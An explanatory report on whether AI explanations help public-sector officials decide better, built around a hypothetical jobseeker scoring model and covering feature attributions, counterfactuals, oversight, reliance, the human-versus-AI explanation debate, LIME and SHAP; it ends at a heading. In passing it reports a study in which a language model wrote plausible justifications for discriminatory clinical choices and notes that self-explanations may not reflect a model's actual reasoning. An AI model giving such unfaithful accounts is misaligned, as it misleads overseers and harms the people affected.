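# Do AI explanations help people make better decisions, and what can they not show in the public sector?

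## What is an AI explanation, and how is it meant to help?

An AI explanation is shown with an AI system's output and describes why the system produced it. Hospitals, courts and public offices increasingly give their staff AI recommendations, in the form of a score, a category or written advice, to consider before deciding. Many of these systems are too complex for staff to follow, and a research field called explainable AI (XAI) develops ways to describe what they do in terms people can understand. Knowing why a system gave its advice may help an official notice when the advice is mistaken, and may make it easier for the public authority to account for the decision afterwards.

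Employment offices are a good example of how this should work. Long-term unemployment, which *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) defines as unemployment of more than a year, is expensive for the state and hard on the people who experience it, so offices try to identify those at risk early. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), employment services in several countries now do this with scoring models, which turn facts about a case into a number or category. The score's role varies. In Flanders, according to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), it has only helped caseworkers and managers choose whom to contact first.

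Estonia's OTT, a decision support tool for employment counsellors, already comes with explanations. Before 2020, counsellors weighed roughly 45 indicators by hand, according to the OECD's AI policy catalogue entry *OTT2* (2026). Leinuste's (2021) presentation from inside the service, *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES*, shows a sample of what they now see: a 36% chance of moving into work, rated "very low", an 18% chance of becoming unemployed again afterwards, and the main factors behind the assessment.

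Suppose a smaller office uses a similar tool. A man of 52 registers after losing his job in a warehouse. His record shows no vocational qualification, two earlier periods of unemployment, and three years of unbroken work before the redundancy. The model puts his risk of long-term unemployment at 72%, meaning it predicts that about 72 of 100 people with records like his will still be out of work after a year. The office has a limited number of places in intensive support, which includes weekly meetings and a personal training plan. The system recommends a place for anyone whose risk is 65% or above, and a caseworker must decide whether to offer him one.

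Without an explanation, she sees only the 72% and the recommendation. If these disagree with her own impression of the man, she cannot tell which is wrong. An explanation also gives her reasons, which she can check against the file and the man in front of her. She may find, for example, that he earned a qualification abroad that nobody entered.

### Five kinds of explanation

The commonest kind for a scoring model is a feature attribution, which gives the amount by which each fact about the case raised or lowered the output. The caseworker's screen might start from the office's average risk of 40% and then list: age 52, plus 14 points; no vocational qualification, plus 11; two earlier periods of unemployment, plus 10; three years of unbroken work, minus 3. The total is 72. (Real models seldom add up so simply, and there are several competing methods for dividing the credit.)

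A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the output if everything else had stayed the same. If the same man had held a vocational qualification, for example, his score would have been 58% and the system would not have recommended intensive support. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The form suits the way people ask for reasons, since "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?" *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating tasks to AI agents, takes this point from earlier research on explanation.

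In the counterfactual, having a qualification lowers the man's score by 14 points, but the attribution gave the missing qualification only 11. Both figures can be right because the counterfactual compares his score with the one he would get if he had a qualification, while the attribution compares it with the average jobseeker's. If about a fifth of jobseekers lack a qualification, that average already includes about 3 of the 14 points.

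Both figures describe the model's output, not the labour market. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes what a system's output depends on, which need not match how the world works. The model would have returned 58% for a man with a certificate, but that doesn't show whether taking a course would get this man a job sooner. A caseworker who treats the 58% as evidence that it would may give him bad advice.

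An AI explanation can also show similar past cases. The screen might show the ten former jobseekers whose records are closest to the current jobseeker's, seven of whom were still unemployed a year later. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys these methods, which all need a way to measure how similar two cases are. Comparing the raw facts mostly reveals something about the data, so newer methods compare the model's internal representations of the cases, or give more weight to the facts the model relies on. Even then, the reader may not see what makes two cases alike. A caseworker might notice that most of the ten had worked in warehouses, when the model had matched them on age.

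The fourth kind needs no separate explanation, because the model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. Suppose the office used a points table instead: two points for being over 50, two for having no vocational qualification, one for each earlier period of unemployment, and minus one for three years of unbroken work. The man scores five points, which the caseworker could check on paper. Among past jobseekers with that score, 72% were still unemployed after a year.

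The last kind of explanation comes from language models, which read and write text. An office could give one the man's whole file, including interview notes, and ask for advice with reasons. The model might write that it recommends intensive support because warehouse jobs in the district are disappearing and the man has no qualification to fall back on. This is called a self-explanation. It is the easiest of the five kinds to read, and it can draw on information that no scoring model represents as a number. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* points out that "a retrievable statement of reasoning is not retrievable reasoning". The explanation is more text from the same model, with no calculation attached that anyone can follow.

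### Added afterwards or built in

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) separates post hoc methods, which developers apply to an existing model, from models that are interpretable by design. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases are normally post hoc. The points table is an interpretable model. A self-explanation fits neither category well, because no separate method produces it and it does not show the model's calculation.

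The division matters because a post hoc explanation can differ from the thing it explains. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the usual explanation as a second model built to imitate most of the first model's behaviour. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the output, however convincing it sounds. An interpretable model's own calculation is automatically faithful, but someone has to check any other explanation. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes a question about whether an explanation comes from the model that made the decision or from a surrogate, a stand-in for that model.

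Rudin adds that interpretable models have the practical advantage of letting people see which factors they leave out. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know that. With our points table, the caseworker can see at once that health, childcare and the state of the local economy are not included. She could not tell from a list of the four largest attributions whether those factors were absent from the model or merely had small attributions.

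### Three audiences

The caseworker, the jobseeker, and a court or auditor who later reviews what the office did might all need the explanation, but they want different things from it.

The caseworker needs information about this case that she can check during a short appointment. In the Estonian service, according to Leinuste's figures, the counsellors with the largest caseloads have 220 to 320 clients each and about 20 minutes of counselling per client. The caseworker also needs to know how often the tool is wrong and for what sort of person, and no explanation of a single score contains that information. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that jobseekers and employment counsellors ask about a tool of this kind, including questions about its likely mistakes, the reliability of its predictions, its purpose, who is responsible for it, and whether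 the data are correct.

Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for explanations given to the person affected: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a different result next time. An explanation can serve one of these aims and not another. Suppose a second jobseeker scored 60% and got no place. A faithful counterfactual might be that she would have got one with one more period of unemployment on her record. If the office's file has left out such a period, this explanation is what she needs for a complaint, but it would be absurd as advice on what to do next. She must also know that there was a score. In *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025), a letter about the use of OTT, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler) asked the employment service to make this, among other things, clearer on its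 website.

A reviewer asks whether the office was entitled to decide as it did. In its *Explaining decisions made with AI summary*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in one decision, from process-based ones, which cover how the organisation governed the system while designing and using it. An auditor needs a good deal of process-based explanation across many cases, including who was responsible at each stage. A court needs a justification: the facts, rules and reasoning that make the decision lawful and defensible. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) call an account of a system's technical workings descriptive and an account of the norms and reasons behind its decisions and its use normative. The five kinds of explanation above are all chiefly descriptive. The attribution shows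 that age added 14 points, but not whether the law allows the office to count age at all.

### Four links between an explanation and a better decision

The case for showing explanations to officials rests on human oversight, a person's power and ability to notice an AI system's errors and correct them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) state in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do it. For an explanation to help an official correct an error in a recommendation, the explanation must be faithful, the official must understand it, it must reveal the error, and the official must act on what it reveals.

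For the man with the unrecorded foreign qualification, the screen lists "no vocational qualification, plus 11", and this entry did contribute to his score. The caseworker reads the line correctly and asks him about it, and he produces the certificate. She corrects the record, his score falls to 58%, and the place goes to somebody else.

Every link can break. The display might put the 11 points down to his age, because the method that divides the credit got it wrong, and then she never asks about certificates. Or the list is right and she misreads it, taking 72% for his chance of finding work. (The Estonian tool does report the chance of finding work, so a counsellor who moved between the two offices would have to turn the scale round.)

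The third link is the least obvious. Suppose the man has a signed contract for a job that starts in three weeks. The model has no field for that, so the list of factors shows nothing wrong, even if it is faithful and well understood. Only what he says in the interview can correct the error. Real tools also miss such information. The Estonian letter notes that clients often talk about their health during counselling. OTT does not use what they say, though the counsellor may take it into account.

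An official who notices an error in an AI's output may still do nothing about it. Austria developed a jobseeker scoring tool, which never went live, that was designed to let counsellors overrule its grouping of a client only if they gave a reason. This is a sensible safeguard, but it also makes disagreeing a little more work for a counsellor with a full waiting room. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An explanation can supply some of the knowledge, but it does not help with the other three conditions.

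The whole chain is also less reliable than any single link. If each of the four links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chain would hold about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### Following advice and rejecting it

The chain concerns errors, but much of the advice an official sees will be right, and rejecting good advice also does harm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the standard terms. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. In our office, the caseworker overrelies if she gives the man a place because of the 72% and never learns about his certificate. Underreliance is rejecting a correct recommendation. This would happen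 if there were no certificate and the record were complete, but she decided he would manage alone because he seemed confident and energetic. Appropriate reliance is following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The caseworker does this when she finds the certificate and withholds the place, and she would also do it if there were no certificate and she offered him the place.

The 72% is a probability, so it could still be sound if the man found work within a month. It implies that 28 in 100 such people will find a job within the year. The recommendation in the first case is wrong because of the missing fact, whether or not he finds work.

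Agreement with good advice doesn't prove much either. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight combinations of a person's first judgment, the system's advice and the final decision, each of which can be right or wrong. If the caseworker had already decided to offer support, her agreement with a correct recommendation may be a coincidence, so one stricter measure of reliance counts only the cases in which the person and the system at first disagreed. Raees and Papangelis also cite other researchers' point that correct advice can come with an incorrect explanation, and an official who notices the error may reject the advice too.

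Persuading officials to follow the system more often therefore does not solve the problem. Suppose its recommendations are right in 80 cases out of 100. A caseworker who follows all of them makes 80 good decisions and 20 bad ones, with no underreliance but as much overreliance as possible. To do better, she has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, so an explanation helps her only if it helps her tell which are wrong.

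## Can AI systems explain their decisions more easily than people can?

Without a model, the caseworker would decide herself who gets intensive support. If a jobseeker asked why he had no place, she would give him an answer, probably a sensible one, but neither he nor her manager could check whether it gave her real reasons. In *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten argues that anyone who wants to understand how a decision was made is better off with an algorithm than with a person.

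Felten's example is a process for awarding a benefit that might be biased against a disadvantaged group. An official can lie about her motives, or believe she was fair when an unconscious bias influenced her. With an algorithm, an investigator can confirm that group membership was not an input, rerun a case with the membership changed, or compare the group's results with everyone else's. Felten adds that when an algorithm seems impenetrable, it is usually because somebody is keeping it or its data secret.

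The strongest version of the claim is that an AI system can explain any output immediately and with almost no effort, that the explanation will be true because the whole calculation is available on a computer, and that outsiders can test the system in ways nobody can test an official. But a decision-maker can have one of these advantages without the others.

AI systems can almost certainly produce explanations more easily than people can. A language model will write reasons for any answer as often as anyone asks, and software can list attributions beside every score. But these explanations can be false. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of clinical decisions, a model built to reason step by step often produced plausible medical justifications for discriminatory choices. Only measurement can show how often self-explanations and attributions are faithful. A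 system that gives no explanations can still be easy to test. The office could feed altered records to a scoring model that showed only a number and learn a good deal about it.

### How well people know their own reasons

The argument that officials cannot easily explain their decisions starts from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People in these studies were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, and sometimes aware of it but not of its effect. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a response by working out what would plausibly cause it, not by observing its actual cause. Such an explanation can still be right if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

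In their best-known demonstration, as described in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers asked passers-by to judge the quality of clothes laid out in a row and pick a favourite. People chose the right-most article far more often than the others. The order was random, so differences between the clothes cannot explain the pattern. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it and offered other reasons.

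How much this proves is still in dispute. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings version of the experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. The position effect also shows up only when someone compares many people's choices, so a passer-by who saw one row of clothes once had no means of seeing it. She may have been right that she liked the fabric and wrong only to rule out position as a further influence.

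A better test would catch people giving reasons that could not be the real ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran such a test in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

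According to the British Psychological Society's report on the experiment, the reasons participants gave for these false choices were as emotionally engaged, detailed and confident as their reasons for real ones. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants had missed the swap and were not just too polite to mention it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented the work as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's, which until then had been very widely cited but not followed by an experimental programme. Later researchers tried the method on other kinds of choice, including financial decisions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

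So an honest, detailed and confident explanation can be false, and a listener may have no way to tell. The experiment does not show how often people's reasons are false when nobody has tampered with their choices. People also pick a face quickly and by taste, whereas the caseworker has a file, criteria and some time to think.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) cites a review which found that prejudicial media coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, though nearly all of them try hard to be impartial. It also cites research suggesting that people can keep only three or four relationships in mind at a time. If that is right, the Estonian counsellors who used to assess about 45 indicators by hand can hardly have weighed them all together, whatever they wrote in the file.

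Suppose our caseworker turns a man down partly because he reminds her of a difficult client. When he asks why, she cites his three years of unbroken work. This is true, and it is a respectable reason to think he will manage alone, but nobody, including her, can establish whether it was *her* reason.

### Why officials seem easier to understand

It is odd that human decisions cause so much less worry than algorithmic ones if people's accounts of themselves are this unreliable. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that an illusion of understanding is part of the reason. The researchers ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Some participants considered how a judge assesses the risk of reoffending, how a recruiter assesses video interviews, or how a radiologist reads scans. Others considered an algorithm doing the same job. Half of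 each group rated their understanding of the process straight away, from 1 to 7. The other half had to explain the process in detail first.

| Who or what decides | Average rating given at once | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
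| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who gave their ratings immediately rated the judge 1.39 points higher than the algorithm, while those who first tried to explain rated the judge only 0.19 points higher. The gap also shrank for the recruiter and the radiologist, though a fair part of it remained for the recruiter.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same, but are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and told others that it is very hard. Participants rated their understanding, tried to explain the process, and then rated their understanding again. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told the task was easy, but by only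 0.48 among those told it was hard, because the second group had been less confident to begin with. The message made no reliable difference to the ratings for the algorithm.

These are laypeople's ratings of their own understanding, so they don't measure how transparent judges or algorithms are. They cast doubt on the feeling that human decisions are clear, so that feeling is a weak reason to prefer a human decision. The ratings for algorithms were low throughout and also fell, so they don't suggest that people find algorithms clear.

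### Running the case again

Felten's best argument is that AI systems can be tested. Suppose the office's model takes sex into account. Someone in the audit team changes only "male" to "female" in the 52-year-old warehouse worker's record and runs the model again. The score is now 64%, just under the threshold, so the system would not have recommended a place for a woman with the same record. The test takes a minute, and anyone with access to the model would get the same result. The team could repeat it with every record from last year and count how many recommendations depended on that one field.

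Nobody can run this test on the caseworker. She can't forget her appointment with the man and then assess a woman with the same history. She can imagine what she would have done, but that is another report on her own mind, open to the doubts that Nisbett and Wilson raised. An auditor could send many caseworkers invented files that are identical except for the applicant's sex and compare their answers. This would reveal a good deal about the office as a whole, but rather little about why this caseworker refused this man.

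The rerun test is a real advantage. It works whether or not an explanation is true, and it can expose a false one. A counterfactual explanation is a claim about what a rerun would produce, so an auditor can check it by rerunning the system.

This advantage is still narrower than the Princeton CITP post implies with its remark that "the algorithm can tell you how it got from inputs to outputs". A rerun shows that the output depends on a fact, but not how the system calculates the output from that fact. The auditor also needs access to the system, which a supplier may refuse. A language model may give different answers when run twice on the same file, so a single rerun of one proves little.

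Readers of the post raised two further difficulties in the comments. If the office removes sex from the model, the rerun has no field to change, but part-time work and gaps in employment may stand in for sex, and women may still get fewer recommendations. One commenter points out that a small effect of this kind, say one percentage point, would be hard to detect. If the model recommends support for about 40% of jobseekers, an auditor needs roughly 38,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, and a small office would never have that many.

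Another commenter describes an aunt, a biology professor, who handed over her class's test and homework scores and asked for weights that would give certain students the grades she had already picked for them. Anyone could have inspected those weights and correctly recalculated the grades with different scores, but this would not have shown that the students got their grades because the professor wanted them to. For the same reason, the audit team can find out what a 65% threshold does to each jobseeker but has to ask a manager why the office chose it.

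In our office, the model also only makes a recommendation. The audit team can rerun it to check the 72%, but the decision depends partly on how the caseworker interpreted that figure, which is as hard to test as it was before.

### Do people hold AI to a double standard?

Zerilli and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the evidence about human reasons. They think critics and regulators ask AI for a depth of explanation that officials have never had to give. One of their targets is a 2018 report from a committee of the UK House of Lords, which said that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life was acceptable unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

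1. An official's stated reasons do not reveal the mental process behind her decision, and sometimes they misdescribe it.
2. Courts, managers and the public nevertheless accept such reasons as enough to justify what she did.
3. Explanations of the same kind are available for opaque AI systems, and they are no less informative.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
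5. So it is a mistake to demand a deeper explanation from an AI system than from an official who makes the same decision.

The first premise rests on the psychological evidence. To support the second, Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, those reasons fully explain her choice for ordinary purposes, and describing her neurons would only make the explanation harder to follow. Zerilli and colleagues think administrative decisions have the same form but involve more beliefs.

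Zerilli and colleagues support the third premise with examples from car insurance. A driver might see a list of factors, such as age and night driving, with marks showing how much each one counted. Or she might read that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. In this report's terms, the list is a feature attribution and the statement about night driving is a counterfactual explanation. Zerilli and colleagues compare the list to a judge's sentencing remarks.

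This is the weakest step in the argument. The list and the judge's remarks have a similar form, which shows that both are easy to give and read. Either could be false, and the argument includes no measurement of how often each one is, so it doesn't show that they are equally reliable.

Zerilli and colleagues' fourth premise is more attractive, but it does not support their conclusion. The Estonian counsellor with the largest caseload sees about 300 people, while a national model scores everyone who registers. Their reply to this sort of objection is that some officials also affect millions, and that high stakes call for a strict standard whoever decides. That seems right, but it also means that a model used across a country should face far more scrutiny than any one caseworker, which in practice is most of what the critics were asking for.

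They also reject the argument that machines need a stricter standard because machines can't be punished. They argue that fines and dismissal exist to correct bad motives, which machines don't have. But the people who buy, set up and run the model do have motives, as the biology professor did.

Felten's claim also complicates the argument of Zerilli and colleagues, who write that, as far as they know, nobody in the explainable AI literature has argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people. They conclude that one important reason for a double standard does not arise, but Felten makes that very argument in his post. If he is right, the office has a reason to require more explanation for its model's decisions than for its staff's, because it can get more. Anyone who says AI decisions are easier to explain than people's can't then cite people's poor self-knowledge to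 excuse AI from explanation.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but object to a particular form of it. They accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified for AI that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, take the related view that fairness and the chance to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on understanding why the decision is correct. That understanding may well be what matters to most jobseekers. But a woman who suspects she was denied a place because of her sex wants to know what affected the score, which a good justification for the result would not show.

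### When a stricter standard is warranted

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two situations in which they would ask for more explanation from an algorithm than from a person. One is a design fault, and their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability system relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned and sent a wrong reading of the plane's angle, the system pushed the nose down. One could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation has the form Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't tell engineers what they need to know, that one faulty sensor was enough to make the system push the nose down.

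The same could happen on a smaller scale in our office. Suppose the software treats every blank in the qualifications field as "none". The caseworker's screen then lists "no vocational qualification, plus 11", which accurately shows how the score was calculated. Someone would have to check how the software imports records to find out why so many people with foreign certificates score too high.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that a design explanation is sometimes the right one for a person's behavior too. If a neurological disorder makes somebody swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than a wish to insult people does. But engineers can usually examine and change an algorithm's design, while nobody can do much of either with a brain, and people are more responsible for what they can design. They also mention in passing that people have a right to privacy that protects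 them from intrusive forms of transparency. An employer may not search a caseworker's mind for prejudice, even if that were possible, but can run a model ten thousand times to test for it, because a model has no right to privacy.

I think this argument works better for the engineer and the auditor than for the caseworker. Somebody must be able to examine the design, but that doesn't mean every explanation on the caseworker's screen has to include it.

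They call their other situation a proper black box. For example, a network that recognises dogs in pictures takes the colours of pixels as inputs and may combine them into quantities that no one has a word for. No "reason" we attribute to it will reliably predict what it does with the next picture, so the third premise of the double-standard argument fails. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to rely on explanations of the design instead. This applies only partly to the office's model, whose inputs are at least familiar facts such as age and qualifications. If a system is that opaque, a description of its layers and weights would not help a reviewer much. She would do better with tests, or with the simpler models that Rudin recommends.

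Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that opaque AI may be as transparent as people but still thinks it needs a stricter standard. Hill argues that people's hidden mental processes are stable, much the same from person to person and relatively safe. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and learn from very different data, so their hidden processes can include things that no person would do. An AI system may discriminate and conceal it in new ways, whereas human racism is at least predictable.

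*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) discusses a hypothetical use of a much-cited hospital model. In the model's data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, so the model learned to predict a lower risk for them. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit would send home the patients who most needed treatment, a mistake no doctor would make.

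A model could easily mislead an employment office about who needs help. If past caseworkers gave most of their support to people with two earlier periods of unemployment, and the support worked, the model might learn that such people do well and recommend that the office stop helping them.

Hill does not measure how uniform human judgment is, and the contrast is less clear inside one office, where twenty caseworkers may disagree about a file that a fixed scoring model always scores the same. Hill's point is stronger across models and over time, since the next version may fail in a new way. That supports testing each version more than it supports adding explanations. Hill is alarmed by AI that explains itself the way people do, partly because a plausible reason could make a strange error look familiar.

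### What people do after they give a reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people invent reasons for their decisions but thinks the comparison with AI leaves out what happens after they give those reasons. Someone who gives a reason commits herself to it. Others expect her to act on it again and criticise her if she doesn't, so she tends to bring her later decisions into line with it. In this way, a reason that had nothing to do with the first decision can become a cause of the next one.

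Some of the evidence comes from choice blindness experiments. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they kept picking the one they had defended, not the one they had originally chosen. In another experiment that Peters cites, researchers gave people false feedback saying they supported the opposite of a policy statement they had just endorsed. Many did not notice and explained why they held that opposite view. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

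Suppose the caseworker refuses a man a place and writes in his file that three years of unbroken work show he can find a job without help. A week later she sees a woman with a similar record and four years of unbroken work. If she wants to offer the woman a place, her manager can ask what is different. She must then refuse the woman for the same reason, find a relevant difference, or admit that her earlier reason was poor.

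An explanation does not commit the model in this way. Its screen lists "three years of unbroken work, minus 3". If the attribution method is wrong and the model hardly uses work history, displaying that line does not change how the model scores the next person, and the same false line can appear on a thousand more screens. Peters gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while the explanation lists age, because the two are correlated in the records. This mismatch will continue until a person notices it.

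An auditor can use the rerun test to catch a false explanation from the model. If she changes three years of work to none and the score stays the same, the line citing those years is false. Nobody can run that check on the caseworker's note. The caseworker's reasons may become truer as she acts on them, while the model's false explanation stays false but is much easier to catch.

Peters's argument has limits, some of which Peters acknowledges. Giving a reason commits a caseworker in later decisions, but it doesn't give the man she refused a more accurate account of why she refused him. People also sometimes fail to act on the reasons they give, and no study that Peters knows of has compared how well human reasons and AI explanations predict later decisions. Peters treats the rarity of accusations of inconsistency as a sign that people are reliable. In an office where each caseworker sees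 her clients alone, it may only mean that nobody compares the files. People can also commit to a bad reason as firmly as to a good one, like the participants who stuck with a face they had first rejected.

The contrast also holds only for explanations that developers add to an opaque model. With the points table, the stated reason is the calculation, so every later case follows it exactly. A language model that writes new reasons for each file is at the other extreme. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that we want each explanation to be principled and the principles to fit together from one case to the next. An office could check this by comparing a hundred self-explanations, though few caseworkers would ever see more than one at a time.

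The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose reply Peters summarises, thinks it is a mistake to compare one brain with one network. Officials work inside institutions, where professional norms, written reasons and appeals can correct for the weaknesses of a single mind. Adams similarly argues that a human decision can be explained by its social setting even when the person who made it can't explain it. If our caseworker can't say why she refused so many people in March, her training, the manual and the number of places left that month might explain it.

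Zerilli and colleagues have less confidence in these safeguards. Appeals often need a court's permission, and higher courts are reluctant to revisit how a judge used discretion or assessed a witness. Group members have to justify themselves, but the rest of the group may accept a bad justification. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue when the request included "because I have to make copies", even though this gave no reason for going first.

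This shows that institutions correct officials imperfectly, which is a fair objection to relying on them completely, but they may still make a difference. They can also check decisions made with AI. The office can let jobseekers complain about a score, have a manager sample the recommendations and give a tribunal access to the model. It can also rerun the model, which it could never do with staff alone. Much depends on what reaches the reviewer. If the caseworker accepts the 72% score and then writes up the decision in her own words, the tribunal will read human reasons and may never learn that there was a score to test.

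## How are a scoring model's outputs explained, and how can the explanation be wrong?

A tribunal that does receive the 72% will probably also get a list of attributions, and then has to decide how far to trust the list. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods for producing such lists, don't need access to the model's inner workings. The software sends altered records to the model and uses the resulting scores to work out how much each fact mattered.

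### LIME: a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply among cases close to the one in question. For the 52-year-old warehouse worker, the software would do the following:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of his record, for example one with an age of 47, one with a qualification, and one with both changes.
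2. Run the scoring model on every copy and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is large if the copy resembles his real record and close to zero if it doesn't.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted scores. Usually this is a sum with one coefficient per fact and a limit on the number of facts.
5. Show the coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, the software looks for the formula g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the scoring model, π is the set of weights from step 3, L measures how far g's outputs are from f's (with close copies counting most), and Ω penalizes g's complexity.

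An explanation can reveal why a model with high accuracy should not be trusted. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

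But a simple formula can misdescribe a complex model even for cases similar to the one being explained. Suppose the office's model adds 12 points to everyone's risk at age 50 and otherwise ignores age. A straight line fitted to copies aged 42 to 62 would rise by a little under one point per year. The caseworker would wrongly conclude that the man's risk rises at his next birthday, and she would not learn that age matters only at 50. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist where a model bends sharply. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing that figure too.

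### SHAP: dividing the score among the facts

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the facts the model used about that person.

A simplified version of the office's model might use only two facts, the man's age and the number of months he has spent unemployed in the past. With neither fact known, the score is the office average, 0.40. With his age alone it is 0.50, with his months of unemployment alone it is 0.60, and with both it is 0.72. The software adds the facts one at a time and measures how much each one raises the score. The order matters because each fact raises the score more when the other is already there, so the software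 tries both orders and averages the increases for each fact.

| Order | Rise due to age | Rise due to months unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then months | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22 |
| Months, then age | 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The explanation assigns 0.11 (11 percentage points) to age and 0.21 (21 percentage points) to months unemployed. Together they account for the whole gap of 0.32 between the average score and the man's.

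The Shapley formula does the same for any number of facts:

φᵢ = the sum, over every group S that leaves out fact i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share that goes to fact i.
- n is the number of facts the model uses.
- S is a group of the other facts, which may be empty, and |S| is the number of facts in it.
- v(S) is the score when only the facts in S are known, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the score once fact i joins them.
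- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1.

The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. With two facts, it is always one half, so age gets ½ × (0.50 − 0.40) + ½ × (0.72 − 0.60) = 0.11.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this formula is the only way to give each fact one number that meets three conditions. The numbers add up to the actual score, a missing fact gets zero, and a fact's number never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before. If the model adds up its terms and the facts are independent of one another, each fact's number is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between this person's value and the average. This is why the missing qualification in the first example got only 11 points when it was worth 14.

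For larger models, the software tries a sample of the possible groups of facts and estimates the rest, because 45 facts can form about 35 trillion groups.

### Filling in what is missing

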